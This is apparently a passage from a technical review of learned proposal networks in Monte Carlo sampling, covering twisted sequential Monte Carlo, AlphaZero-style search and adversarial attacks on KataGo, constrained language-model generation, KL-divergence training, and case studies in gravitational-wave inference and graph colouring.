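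Every estimate appears once above the line and once below it, so they all cancel. In the three-hypothesis example, the faulty surrogate can serve as a twist. The program resamples once using the estimates and then applies the true score. These are the expected figures for 1,000 particles, rounded:

| Stage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles proposed | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Weight using the estimate | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
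| Particles after resampling | 429 | 429 | 143 |
| True score divided by estimate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of final weight | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Stopping after the resampling step would give A 43%, the same answer as the surrogate likelihood. The final correction brings it back to 60%.

A bad twist makes individual runs less reliable. With the faulty surrogate, the final weights have an effective sample size of about 890 out of 1,000. If the estimate for A were a hundredth of the true figure, only about 15 particles would still hold A after resampling. Together they would carry 60% of the final weight, and the effective sample size would be about 41. A run with ten particles would usually lose A altogether. The estimator of *Z* would still be unbiased, but the estimate from such a run would be far from the true value.

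The twist also must not assign zero to an unfinished sentence that could still end well, because the program would discard the sentence before the true score could correct the mistake.

### Tree search with learned values

Programs that play Go and chess also use a network to estimate how promising a position is, but they usually have to choose a move before any true score is available. Many of them are modeled on AlphaZero, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* introduced in 2017. AlphaZero's network starts from random settings and learns only from games against itself. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training.

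The network has two outputs. The policy is a probability for each legal move, and the value is an estimate of how the game will end. The search program builds a tree of possible continuations, usually adding one position at a time. It starts at the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at each position *x* the move *a* with the highest score. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) gives the most common scoring rule, known as PUCT:

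$$\text{PUCT}(a \mid x) = \bar Q(x, a) + C\,\pi_\theta(a \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)}}{1 + N(x, a)}$$

Here *Q̄(x, a)* is the average value found so far after move *a*, *π<sub>θ</sub>(a | x)* is the network's policy, *N(x)* is the number of visits to the position, *N(x, a)* is the number of those visits in which the search tried move *a*, and *C* is a constant. The first term favours moves with high average values so far. The second favours moves that have high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried. When the walk reaches a new position, the network estimates the position's value, and the program averages that estimate into every position along the path. After a set number of visits, the program generally plays one of the most visited moves.

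The network's policy and value outputs can both steer the search away from a good move. Suppose *C* is 1 and the values are chances of winning. The network gives one move a policy of 70% and an average value of 0.9. It gives another a policy of 1% and, after a single visit, a value of 0.5. If those values don't change, the program won't try the second move again until it has made about 6,700 visits. If the second move is the only good one, a search of 4,096 visits will miss it.

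KataGo's version of the search takes an exact result from the rules only when a line of play reaches the end of a game. Everywhere else, *Q̄* is an average that includes the network's estimates. These estimates don't cancel as they do in a particle sampler with a twist function, which replaces its last estimate with the true score, because a Go program usually has to move while most of its lines are unfinished. Finished games would eventually dominate an unlimited search, but Go has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, far too many to search in practice. Some chess networks look a few moves ahead internally, but that isn't an exact check either.

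The network learns its values from the outcomes of finished games, which are exact, but this corrects it only on the kinds of position that come up when it plays itself.

### The attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

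In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The table shows how often the attacker won when KataGo searched for longer. The attacker used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
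| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

More search helps, and Wang and colleagues found that it made KataGo's judgments of the decisive positions more accurate. But the gain is small for the computation required. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, while KataGo plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. KataGo also ran many search threads in parallel in those games, which tends to weaken its play for a given number of visits.

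Other opponents can exploit the weakness, and other programs share it. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage. Other people have used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attacker gradually stopped winning, and won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used just 32 visits per move. But after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% at 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games.

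*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions, but an attacker still won 56% of games against its May 2024 network at 65,536 visits per move. The second was to train a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final attacker won 42% of games at the same search budget, after using about a quarter of the defender's training computation. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, with a transformer. That version lost 78% of its games at the same budget.

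The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took few resources, but they couldn't produce a network that generalized from the attacks it had seen to slightly different ones. To a human player, the variations were subtle and no harder to defend against.

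There is little recent evidence. The KataGo project reported in September 2026 that it was training new transformer networks, but the earlier transformer result suggests that changing the architecture alone won't remove the weakness. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a live stream that people can beat the best Go programs with deliberately foolish, chaotic play. His remark doesn't show how often this works against the newest networks.

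### Language models under a constraint

A language model can write fluent text but often fails to meet an exact requirement. Sequential Monte Carlo can impose one. The program's target is the model's own distribution multiplied by a constraint score:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\varphi(x)}{Z}$$

Here *p(x)* is the probability the language model gives to text *x*. In the simplest case, *φ(x)* is 1 if the text meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. A text that fails gets zero weight, so the sampler can't return it as a valid answer. If every particle fails, the program has nothing valid to return.

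The constraint leaves the model's relative probabilities unchanged among the texts that pass it, whereas power sampling changes them by raising the model's probabilities to a power. As an example with invented figures, suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the constraint is that the answer must name a city.

| Answer | Model's probability | Meets constraint | Target probability |
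|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 30% | Yes | 60% |
| Canberra | 20% | Yes | 40% |
| "I'm not sure" | 50% | No | 0% |

The model assigns Sydney and Canberra probabilities in a ratio of three to two, and a perfect sampler reproduces that ratio. The constraint has also doubled the chance of a false answer, because it rules out answers that express doubt.

McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models*, used this design for a language tutor whose replies had to contain a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". Each constraint is a short program with two checks. A fast check runs while the sentence is unfinished and might look only for the word "enjoy". A strict check parses the finished sentence. The fast check serves as a twist function, and only the strict check defines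 the target.

With detailed prompts, a language model with half a billion parameters produced the required construction 58% of the time with one particle and 98% of the time with eight. The best earlier result, about 96%, came from a model 140 times larger. On the much harder task of including six constructions in one reply, a model with 8 billion parameters succeeded 38% of the time with one particle and 68% with 32.

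A separate language model produced these figures by judging whether the construction was present, so they measure something slightly different from the strict check. A second judge agreed with the first on 94.5% of the texts in the first experiment. The sampler guarantees only what the checks test for, and some of the checks were wrong. GPT-5.4 wrote the checks for the harder task, and McCurdy and colleagues had to revise those for eight constructions by hand after early runs scored poorly. A teacher can read and correct a check because it is a short program, but can't do the same with the trained network that scores sentences in the study of grammatical structure.

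Meeting a constraint can even mean losing other information. *LatticeBridge* (Alpay and Kilictas, 2026) generated short texts from structured records, including restaurant descriptions that had to contain up to three chosen phrases. Its particle method included all the required phrases in 47% of the restaurant descriptions, compared with 39% for taking the best of 16 ordinary samples. But it included only 53% of all the phrases in the record, compared with 63%. It did add less unsupported detail, with an average of 0.93 terms per text from other restaurants' records, compared with 1.36. The method periodically copies the most promising candidates without fully correcting their weights, so it is not an exact sampler, and the target distribution alone may not explain these results.

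Combining several models doesn't supply the missing guarantee either. In the example of physicists and authors, Chan and colleagues compared their scores with those from a prompt that asked for both at once, "My favorite physicist and author is". Scoring whole sentences under the two separate prompts gave a correlation of 0.958 with the combined prompt, while multiplying the probabilities word by word gave only 0.090. The whole-sentence target captures what the user meant much better, but it is still computed entirely from the model's own probabilities. If two models both assign a higher probability to the same falsehood than to the truth, their product does too.

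To favour true answers, a designer has to put a test of truth into *φ*. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests, so the score can be exact for what those checks cover. For most claims about the world, the available test is another trained network, and its mistakes become part of the target, just as the wrong estimate for A did.

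## How are proposal networks trained?

Training adjusts a proposal network until its proposals come close to the target distribution. Designers start without samples from the target, since the sampler is meant to produce them. They can instead train the network on cases simulated from the model, on scores of its own proposals, or on the output of the sampler it assists.

### Two directions of the KL divergence

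Most of these methods minimize a KL divergence between the target *π* and the proposal distribution *q*. It comes in two versions, the forward KL and the reverse KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

The forward and reverse KL divergences are both zero when the proposal distribution matches the target. The forward KL averages over the target, so it becomes very large if the network almost never proposes some of the target's probable values. The reverse KL averages over the network's proposals, so it penalizes those that are improbable under the target but has no separate penalty for omitting probable values.

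Li, Turner and Liu (2017), in *Approximate Inference with Amortised MCMC*, use a target with two equal bell-shaped peaks, at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the network can propose only from a single Gaussian, the forward KL is lowest when that Gaussian has the target's mean of 0 and variance of 10, while the reverse KL is lowest when it is centered almost exactly on one peak and has nearly the same width.

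| Proposal | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve: mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| One peak: mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

The wide curve wastes proposals because about 25% of them fall between −1 and 1, where the target has only 2% of its probability. Even so, 1,000 weighted draws cover both peaks and have an effective sample size of about 540.

The narrow curve is far worse, but it can look better in a short run. In nearly nine out of ten runs of 100 draws, every draw is positive, the weights are almost equal and the effective sample size is close to 100, even though the draws miss half of the target. The sampler's guarantee still holds in principle, because the curve never quite reaches zero, but only about one draw in 3.5 million falls below −2.

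This failure is called mode collapse. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that if the modes don't overlap, a perfect fit to one of them has a reverse KL of −log *m*, where *m* is that mode's share of the target. The reverse KL is 0.69 nats when the fit misses half of the target, and only 0.11 when it misses a tenth.

### Cases simulated from the model

Minimizing the forward KL seems to require samples from the posterior. Inference compilation avoids this by training on cases simulated from the prior and the likelihood, as other amortized methods do. Among all the simulated cases that share the same observation *y*, the hypotheses *x* follow the posterior for that *y*. Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, therefore minimize

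$$\mathbb{E}_{p(y)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid y)\,\|\,q(x \mid y)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\big[-\log q(x \mid y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

In the fever example, training raises the probability that the network assigns to the diseases each simulated patient has. A program can simulate as many patients as needed and use each one once, so there is no fixed training set for the network to memorize.

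Le and colleagues tested the method on Captchas, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated visitors. They wrote a program that generates such images, and trained networks with about 20 million parameters on roughly 16 million simulated examples for each style. The networks proposed text for an importance sampler. Across seven styles, the system recognized between 91% and 99.9% of simulated test images, taking less than a tenth of a second per image, while an earlier MCMC method took minutes.

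The system initially recognized fewer than 10% of real images from Wikipedia and Facebook. After Le and colleagues adjusted the program's assumptions about font sizes and noise, the rates rose to 81% for Wikipedia and 42% for Facebook. The sampler could not have corrected the mismatch between the program and the real images alone, because its weights came from the same faulty image model as the network's training data. Le and colleagues advise making a model too broad rather than too narrow.

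Because the training objective is an average, rare observations also have little influence on it. Liang, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Metropolis-Hastings with Lightweight Inference Compilation*, trained a small network on a problem with a known answer. Its proposals were accurate for observations that were common in the simulations and less accurate for unusual ones.

### Training against the target's own scores

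Variational training uses the reverse KL and needs no examples. If *γ* is the unnormalized target and *Z* its normalizing constant, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(x) - \log \gamma(x)\big] + \log Z$$

The network proposes candidates, and the program scores each one with *γ*. Training then shifts probability towards candidates whose scores are high relative to the probability the network currently gives them. *Z* is unknown, but training can ignore it because it doesn't depend on the network.

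A more flexible network may still collapse. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (Gabrié, 2026) reviews several reports of this in networks that could have represented every mode. A network with two adjustable peaks could match the example target exactly and bring the reverse KL to zero. But training estimates the divergence from the network's own draws, and *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) points out that a mode the network never samples contributes nothing to the gradient used to update the network's weights. So a network that starts on the target's right-hand peak may never cover the other one.

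One remedy is annealing, which starts with an easier version of the target. Raising a distribution to a power below one flattens it, which physicists call raising the temperature. In the two-peak example, the target is only 2% as high at 0 as at the peaks. Raised to the power 0.1, it is 68% as high, so the network's proposals can easily spread across the whole range. The designer then raises the power to one in steps, training the network at each step.

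Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, derive a formula for the probability of collapse when the target is a mixture of bell curves. A suitable cooling schedule reliably prevents collapse, and experiments with neural networks followed the same pattern. According to Gabrié, the schedule must both start hot and cool slowly. There is still little theory for choosing a schedule for more complicated targets.

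### Sequential tempering

Sequential tempering also goes from easy to hard versions of the target, but it trains the network on the sampler's output by minimizing the forward KL. An ordinary sampler first produces examples at a high temperature, where it can move freely. The network learns from these examples and then proposes moves for a sampler at a slightly lower temperature. An accept-or-reject test corrects the proposals for the new temperature, and the resulting states, including those repeated after rejections, become the next training set.

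*Boosting Monte Carlo simulations of spin glasses using autoregressive neural networks* (McNaughton, Milošević and colleagues, 2020) applied this to a grid of 100 magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. Random couplings pull neighbouring spins in conflicting directions, which creates many separated low-energy arrangements. The network samples the spins one by one, each with a probability that depends on those already sampled. The product of these probabilities is the exact proposal probability that Metropolis–Hastings needs.

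The procedure lowered the temperature from 2 to 0.5, in the model's units, over 15 steps. At each step, the network learned from 100,000 saved states. The acceptance rate rose from about 40% at first to about 75% at low temperatures. In the last simulation, the sampler found a lowest-energy arrangement after 31 moves, while a sampler that flipped one spin at a time took about a million. But the 31 moves followed 14 earlier simulations of about a million moves each, plus the training.

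The direction of the KL divergence still affects the result. Gabrié describes a comparison on a graph-colouring problem that was too hard for this kind of network. Variational training produced solutions of about the right quality but with too little variety, while sequential tempering produced the right variety but often worse solutions than typical samples from the target.

### Learning from the sampler's output

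A designer can also have the network learn from a sampler that runs on the final target throughout. Li, Turner and Liu call their version amortized MCMC. The network draws candidates, an MCMC sampler improves them for *T* steps, and the network learns to produce the improved candidates directly. If *K<sub>T</sub>q* is the distribution after *T* steps of the sampler, one round of training is

$$q_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{q'}\ D\big(K_T\,q_{\text{old}}\ \|\ q'\big)$$

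where *D* measures the difference between two distributions, and may be the forward KL. This is a form of distillation, because the network learns to give in one pass what the sampler reached in many steps.

In the earlier example with hypotheses A, B and C, the untrained network proposes A 20% of the time, but A's target probability is 60%. Suppose each round is one Metropolis–Hastings step followed by perfect training.

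| Training rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 38% | 29% |
| 2 | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| 3 | 58% | 32% | 11% |
| 4 | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The network is trained to copy the distribution its samples follow after the sampler has improved them, which gives the sampler a better start in the next round. A correct MCMC step never increases the reverse KL to the target, but in practice the network can't copy the improved distribution perfectly. Li, Turner and Liu note that convergence isn't guaranteed in general.

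Both of the networks tested on the two-peaked target covered both peaks. Networks were also trained to fill in missing parts of handwritten digits, and those trained by amortized MCMC produced a wider range of plausible digits than a standard variational network. The training method may not account for the whole difference, because the variational network could propose only from a single bell curve for each image, while the others had more freedom. The image experiments also omitted the accept-or-reject test because it slowed learning, and omitting it left the teacher slightly biased.

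Gabrié describes a related method that alternates local MCMC moves, which explore each mode in detail, with proposals from the network, which jump between modes. The network periodically retrains on all the samples so far. The designer usually has to start chains in every important mode, because the forward KL makes the network cover the modes in its training samples but can't reveal one that no chain has visited. The network can also lose a very rare mode if some training batches don't contain it.

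Retraining during a run complicates the proof that the sampler is correct, because the proposals depend on the chain's whole history. The simplest solution is to freeze the network and then use it to draw the final samples.

*Exact Global MCMC with Denoising Diffusion* (2026) applies this kind of training to a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a candidate through many small corrections. Local samplers kept producing new examples while the model trained. The target was a posterior over the 550 weights of a small neural network. The sampler accepted more than 10% of the model's proposals, each of which replaced all 550 weights, while an earlier method's global jumps succeeded less than once in 10,000 attempts. With the model's proposals, a single chain converged 2.8 to 5.5 times faster than with a well-tuned local sampler. But local moves could already cover this posterior,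 so the experiment doesn't show that the model can find modes the local samplers missed.

In games, the teacher is a tree search. AlphaZero searches from a position and then trains its policy to predict the share of visits that each move received. If *s(a)* is move *a*'s share and *π<sub>θ</sub>(a | x)* its probability under the policy, the policy's part of the training loss is

$$-\sum_a s(a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

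This is the forward KL from the search to the policy, apart from a constant. If the policy gives a move 10% probability and the search gives it half the visits, training pushes the policy towards 50%, and the next search of a similar position starts with that move favoured.

An MCMC teacher moves the network towards a fixed target distribution, but a game search has no such target because its visit shares depend on the search rule, the number of visits and the network's own value estimates. If the network undervalues a good move, the search may rarely visit it, and training then lowers the move's probability under the policy.

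### Redrawing everything or one variable

The networks for the spins and the 550 weights make global proposals, which replace the whole hypothesis. A local proposal changes one variable or a small block of variables and keeps the rest. The standard local method is Gibbs sampling, which redraws a variable from its exact distribution given the others. Gibbs moves are always accepted, but they can be slow.

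In the fever example, suppose the sampler is at "A only" and redraws disease B and then disease A in each round. To reach "B only", it has to pass through "A and B", which has a posterior probability of 4%. This takes about 19 rounds on average. A perfect global proposal would suggest "B only" 31% of the time, which is its posterior probability.

Redrawing several linked variables together avoids such traps, but the computation needed to do this exactly grows exponentially with the size of the block. In *Meta-Learning MCMC Proposals*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2017) trained a network to approximate the exact calculation for blocks of nine yes-or-no variables in a grid. The network's inputs are the values of 14 neighbouring variables and the probability tables that link all 23. Because the tables are inputs, the same network works on grids it wasn't trained on. They trained it with the forward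 KL on randomly generated grids.

The network was tested on 180 grids from a 2008 inference competition, with up to 500 variables each. On nearly all of them, its estimates had less error over a 20-minute run than those of one-variable Gibbs sampling. Exact block sampling was more accurate per round, but the network was more accurate for the same computing time because its rounds were faster. Its advantage was smaller in grids where more of the variables strictly determined one another, because those links often extended beyond the nine-variable block.

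Liang and colleagues' Lightweight Inference Compilation proposes values for one variable at a time. Its network takes as input only the variables that directly affect that variable's distribution, known as its Markov blanket. The network in the original inference compilation processes the program's earlier random choices in order, including irrelevant ones. In a test with 100 irrelevant variables, the newer method used 3,358 parameters and trained in 44 seconds, while the original used 21,952 parameters and took 472 seconds. With 100 draws, the newer method had an effective sample size of about 50, compared with 11 for the original. The test was designed to expose this weakness, so the gap may be smaller in other models.

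Liang and colleagues also report that their sampler moved between two distant modes and gave each the right weight, while three standard samplers stayed where they started. The test problem had only one unknown, so redrawing one variable replaced the whole hypothesis. The result is good evidence for training on simulated cases, but it doesn't show whether one-variable moves can escape a trap like the one in the fever example.

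Some recent samplers work between these extremes. Gabrié describes networks called normalizing flows, which turn a list of simple random numbers into a candidate by a reversible calculation. The sampler can redraw a few of those numbers and keep the others. Redrawing more usually makes a bigger move but lowers the acceptance rate. For chignolin, a small protein, redrawing one number at a time worked best. Other methods use the network to propose only a coarse description of a molecule, then adjust the remaining details with ordinary local moves. This seems feasible for descriptions with tens to hundreds of variables, while older methods often worked poorly with more than three or four.

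The best kind of proposal can also change during a run. *Learned proposals in trans-dimensional inference are optimal at equilibrium, not during assembly* (2026) studies problems where the number of components in the hypothesis is unknown. While the sampler is still adding components, it needs proposals that respond to what the current components leave unexplained. A network that ignores the current hypothesis can't do this, though it works well once the sampler has settled. The acceptance rate for adding components didn't reveal this difference, since it was between 9% and 11% with every proposal tested. The paper suggests switching proposals partway through a run but does not test this.

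### Signals that depend on the outer loop

Another approach trains the network on the sampler's accept-or-reject decisions. The acceptance rate alone is a poor objective, because a network can raise it by proposing tiny changes. Li, Sommer and Chen (2020), in *A Neural Network MCMC Sampler That Maximizes Proposal Entropy*, also reward the network for spreading its proposals widely. For a sampler at *x*, their objective is

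$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \alpha(x,y)\big] + \beta\,H\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here *α* is the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance probability, *H* is the entropy of the proposals, which measures their spread, and *β* sets the balance between the two. The program adjusts *β* during training to keep the acceptance rate near a chosen level.

The table shows which training signals would change if a designer replaced one correct outer loop with another. This affects whether training can reward a network for predicting what the loop will do.

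| Training signal | What the outer loop supplies | Does it depend on the loop's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases | Nothing | No |
| Variational training, with or without annealing | Nothing | No |
| Sequential tempering | Samples at each temperature | Only if the loop samples poorly |
| Amortized MCMC | Improved versions of the network's draws | Yes, although the ideal end point is still the target |
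| Search-guided training in games | Visit shares | Yes |
| Acceptance and entropy | Acceptance probabilities | Yes |

A proposal network trained without running the outer loop can still be trained on feedback from the loop later. Wang, Moore and colleagues trained their block proposals this way, but suggested using the acceptance rate as a reward to keep adapting the network while it is in use.

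## When does a learned proposal save work, and when does it fail?

A learned proposal saves work when the network matches the target closely enough for the sampler to use a reasonable fraction of its suggestions, and when the network is reused on enough cases to make up for the computation spent on training. Both conditions get harder to meet as the number of variables grows. Learned proposals have cut some 15-unknown analyses of merging black holes from months to hours. On a graph-colouring problem with 250 unknowns, every learned method in a 2023 study failed.

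### How small mismatches add up

The statisticians Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis proved that importance sampling needs roughly this many draws:

$$n \approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)}$$

The exponent is the forward KL divergence, the average log importance weight over samples from the target. A typical target sample therefore has a weight of about *e*<sup>KL</sup>, so the network proposes it about *e*<sup>KL</sup> times too rarely. The rule holds when most target samples have a log weight close to the average.

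When variables are independent, the divergences between their target and proposal distributions add. Suppose a hypothesis consists of many independent yes-or-no answers. If the target gives each answer even odds but the network proposes "yes" 65.4% of the time, each variable adds 0.05 nats of divergence.

| Variables | Total mismatch | Draws needed | Draws needed with half the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
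| 100 | 5 nats | 148 | 12 |
| 200 | 10 nats | 22,000 | 148 |
| 400 | 20 nats | 485 million | 22,000 |

Doubling the number of variables squares the number of draws needed. To keep the number of draws constant, the network's error per variable has to halve each time the number of variables doubles.

These figures are only rough. With 200 variables, slightly more than half of the target's samples contain 100 or fewer "yes" answers, but the network produces such a sample only about once in 190,000 draws. A run of 22,000 draws would probably include none.

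A Metropolis–Hastings sampler that replaces the whole hypothesis uses the same weights and has the same problem. When the variables are independent, as they are here, updating one block of them at a time avoids the problem. A block of 20 variables has a mismatch of only 1 nat, so it needs about three draws.

### A success: merging black holes

When two black holes merge, they send out gravitational waves, which detectors on Earth record as a brief signal buried in noise. Astronomers want to infer 15 unknowns from the recording, including the masses, the spins, the distance and the position in the sky. They can calculate the likelihood of any set of values, but each calculation requires simulating the wave.

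Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, proposed parameter values with DINGO, a network trained on simulated signals by minimizing the forward KL. They then gave each proposal an importance weight and called the combined method DINGO-IS. They applied it to 42 mergers recorded by the LIGO and Virgo observatories, using two physical models of the waves and 100,000 proposals per event. Sample efficiency is the effective sample size divided by the number of proposals.

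| Wave model | Median sample efficiency | Effective samples per event | Typical time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMRPhenomXPHM | 10.9% | 10,900 | Under 1 hour |
| SEOBNRv4PHM | 4.4% | 4,400 | About 10 hours |

These times are for one graphics processor (GPU) and 64 CPU cores. A standard sampler would take several months per event with the second model. Dax and colleagues report that their sample efficiencies are often about 100 times those of standard samplers. Scoring the proposals in parallel saves further time.

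For most events, the network's answer was already close before importance weighting corrected it. The correction mattered more for GW151012. The network's result for that event was compared with a long MCMC run, using a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, and its largest error in any single parameter's distribution was 0.053 nats. Importance weighting reduced this to 0.002 nats, about the level at which astronomers treat two results as indistinguishable. For this event and one other, the method also estimated the logarithm of the normalizing constant *Z* to within 0.01, while a standard sampler had an uncertainty of about 0.1.

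The small number of unknowns probably explains much of this success. If the log weights are normally distributed, an efficiency of 10.9% corresponds to a total mismatch of about 1.1 nats, or 0.07 nats per parameter, slightly worse than the 0.05 in the yes-or-no example. At 0.07 nats per variable, a problem with 250 variables would need on the order of 100 million draws.

DINGO often failed to learn the phase of the wave and returned the prior, so the researchers also used an exact calculation for the phase. For each proposal, the program calculated the likelihood at 5,001 possible phases and drew one from the resulting distribution. It could reuse most of the simulation, so this took barely longer than a single likelihood calculation.

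### Detecting bad inputs

A very low sample efficiency can reveal an input that the network can't handle. Dax and colleagues ran DINGO-IS on a recording that contained a burst of detector noise and no signal, and the efficiency was about 0.001%. They also altered random noise until the network gave almost the same answer as for GW150914, the first merger detected. The efficiency was 0.006% for the altered noise and 1.48% for the real recording, with the same version of the network.

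As with the faulty surrogate, this check can miss errors in the target itself. In *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning*, Caldarola, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated signals distorted by the gravity of a massive object between the black holes and Earth, an effect called lensing. They analysed the signals with a network and a wave model that both ignored lensing. For a strongly distorted signal, a million draws had an effective sample size of 1, a clear warning. A less distorted signal gave a healthy efficiency of 10.3% because the network had matched the posterior of the model without lensing, even though the estimates of *Z* favoured the lensing model by a factor of about a million.

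### The transformer version

Early versions of DINGO needed a separate network for each combination of detectors and frequency range. Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, trained a transformer on signals with random pieces missing so that one network could handle many combinations. They applied this network, DINGO-T1, to 48 events with 17 such combinations, and its median efficiency was 4.2%. An older type of network, which could analyse only 30 events, had a median of 1.4%.

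Many of the newer analyses used three detectors instead of two, and the extra data make the posterior narrower and harder to match, so the 4.2% doesn't mean that the method has become worse since 2022. On simulated signals, DINGO-T1's median efficiency was 26.9% with one detector, 6.8% with two and 3.3% with three. On the real events, it was 11% when the researchers used only the two detectors from the 2022 study. The 2022 results also benefited from a slower procedure that repeatedly lined up the signal's arrival times at the detectors.

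Kofler and colleagues also report that the 2022 study handled one factor in the likelihood incorrectly. The importance weights couldn't correct this mistake because it was in the target itself.

### A failure: colouring random graphs

Physicists have tested learned proposals on much larger problems. Ciarella, Trinquier and colleagues (2023), in *Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems*, first repeated the earlier success with a two-dimensional grid of 100 magnetic spins. They compared two networks that choose the spins one at a time, a NADE with 64 hidden units and 12,800 parameters and a single-layer MADE with 4,950 parameters. They trained both by sequential tempering, with 100,000 configurations at each temperature.

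The two networks performed equally well, and the sampler accepted nearly all their proposals. At a fairly low temperature, a local sampler took about 0.12 seconds on a laptop to produce a nearly independent configuration, while the learned sampler took about 0.001 seconds. Training took five minutes per temperature, so at that temperature the learned sampler saves time overall after about 2,500 independent configurations. That number is smaller at lower temperatures, where the local sampler slows down sharply.

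The next test was graph colouring. Each graph had 250 points, each linked to 40 others on average, and the program gave each point one of 10 colours. The energy of a colouring is the number of links that join two points of the same colour. Lowering the temperature makes colourings with many such links less likely under the target distribution. Below a temperature of about 0.18, in the model's units, the target breaks up into a huge number of separate regions, and the time a local sampler needs grows exponentially with the number of points.

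Ciarella and colleagues tried MADE networks with one or more layers, NADE networks, and a design that passes information along the graph's links. They also tried versions with separate parameters for each colour, and one of these, a single-layer network called ColoredMADE, performed best. They trained it with two methods, and it failed in a different way with each.

| Training | What the network matched | How the sampler failed |
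|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, on correct samples | The variety of colourings | The proposals had too many clashes, so it rejected almost all of them |
| Reverse KL (variational) | The number of clashes, down to a temperature of 0.3 | The proposals covered only part of the target, so it accepted moves but stayed in one region |

With forward KL training on 1,000 samples, the learned proposal's acceptance rate on new configurations was close to zero even at a temperature of 1. With 100,000 samples, the rate was good at that temperature but fell exponentially as the temperature dropped. The method failed at 0.5, where the local sampler it was meant to improve on still works well.

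The forward KL network failed even when trained on correct samples from long local runs, which also rules out sequential tempering. In a direct test of sequential tempering, the sampler didn't converge to the target distribution, which made each new network worse.

Variational training led to mode collapse. The acceptance rate stayed high, so on its own it would have suggested that the sampler was working.

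Ciarella and colleagues looked for simple explanations for the failure. Larger networks overfitted the training samples, and standard remedies for overfitting made the proposals worse. Swapping colours turns any colouring into as many as 3.6 million equivalent ones, which might have made learning harder. Adding a slight bias towards some colours at each point removed this symmetry but hardly changed the results. The study used fairly small networks and mostly graphs of a single size, and the researchers accept that a better design might succeed. Their explanation agrees with the sample-size rule, because if the KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of variables, the sampler will reject almost every proposal on large problems.

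### Counting the cost of training

Later studies suggest that the outcome depends on how abruptly the target distribution breaks up as the temperature falls. The change is abrupt in graph colouring but gradual in the model that Miyamoto, Ohzeki and Nishikawa (2026) studied in *Dynamical Criticality of a Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo algorithm*. Each spin in this model is linked to three others, chosen at random, and tends to point the opposite way from them. A well-established sampler supplied nearly independent training samples at the final temperature.

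The learned sampler moved away from its starting configuration more than 100 times faster than a local one, counting one network proposal as equal to one attempt to flip every spin. Its advantage grew with the number of spins, *N*, because its number of steps grew as *N*<sup>0.75</sup> while the local sampler's grew about as *N*. However, the number of training samples needed to reach this speed grew as *N*<sup>1.47</sup>. Doubling the system therefore multiplies the learned sampler's steps by about 1.7 and the local sampler's by about 2, but it multiplies the training samples by about 2.8.

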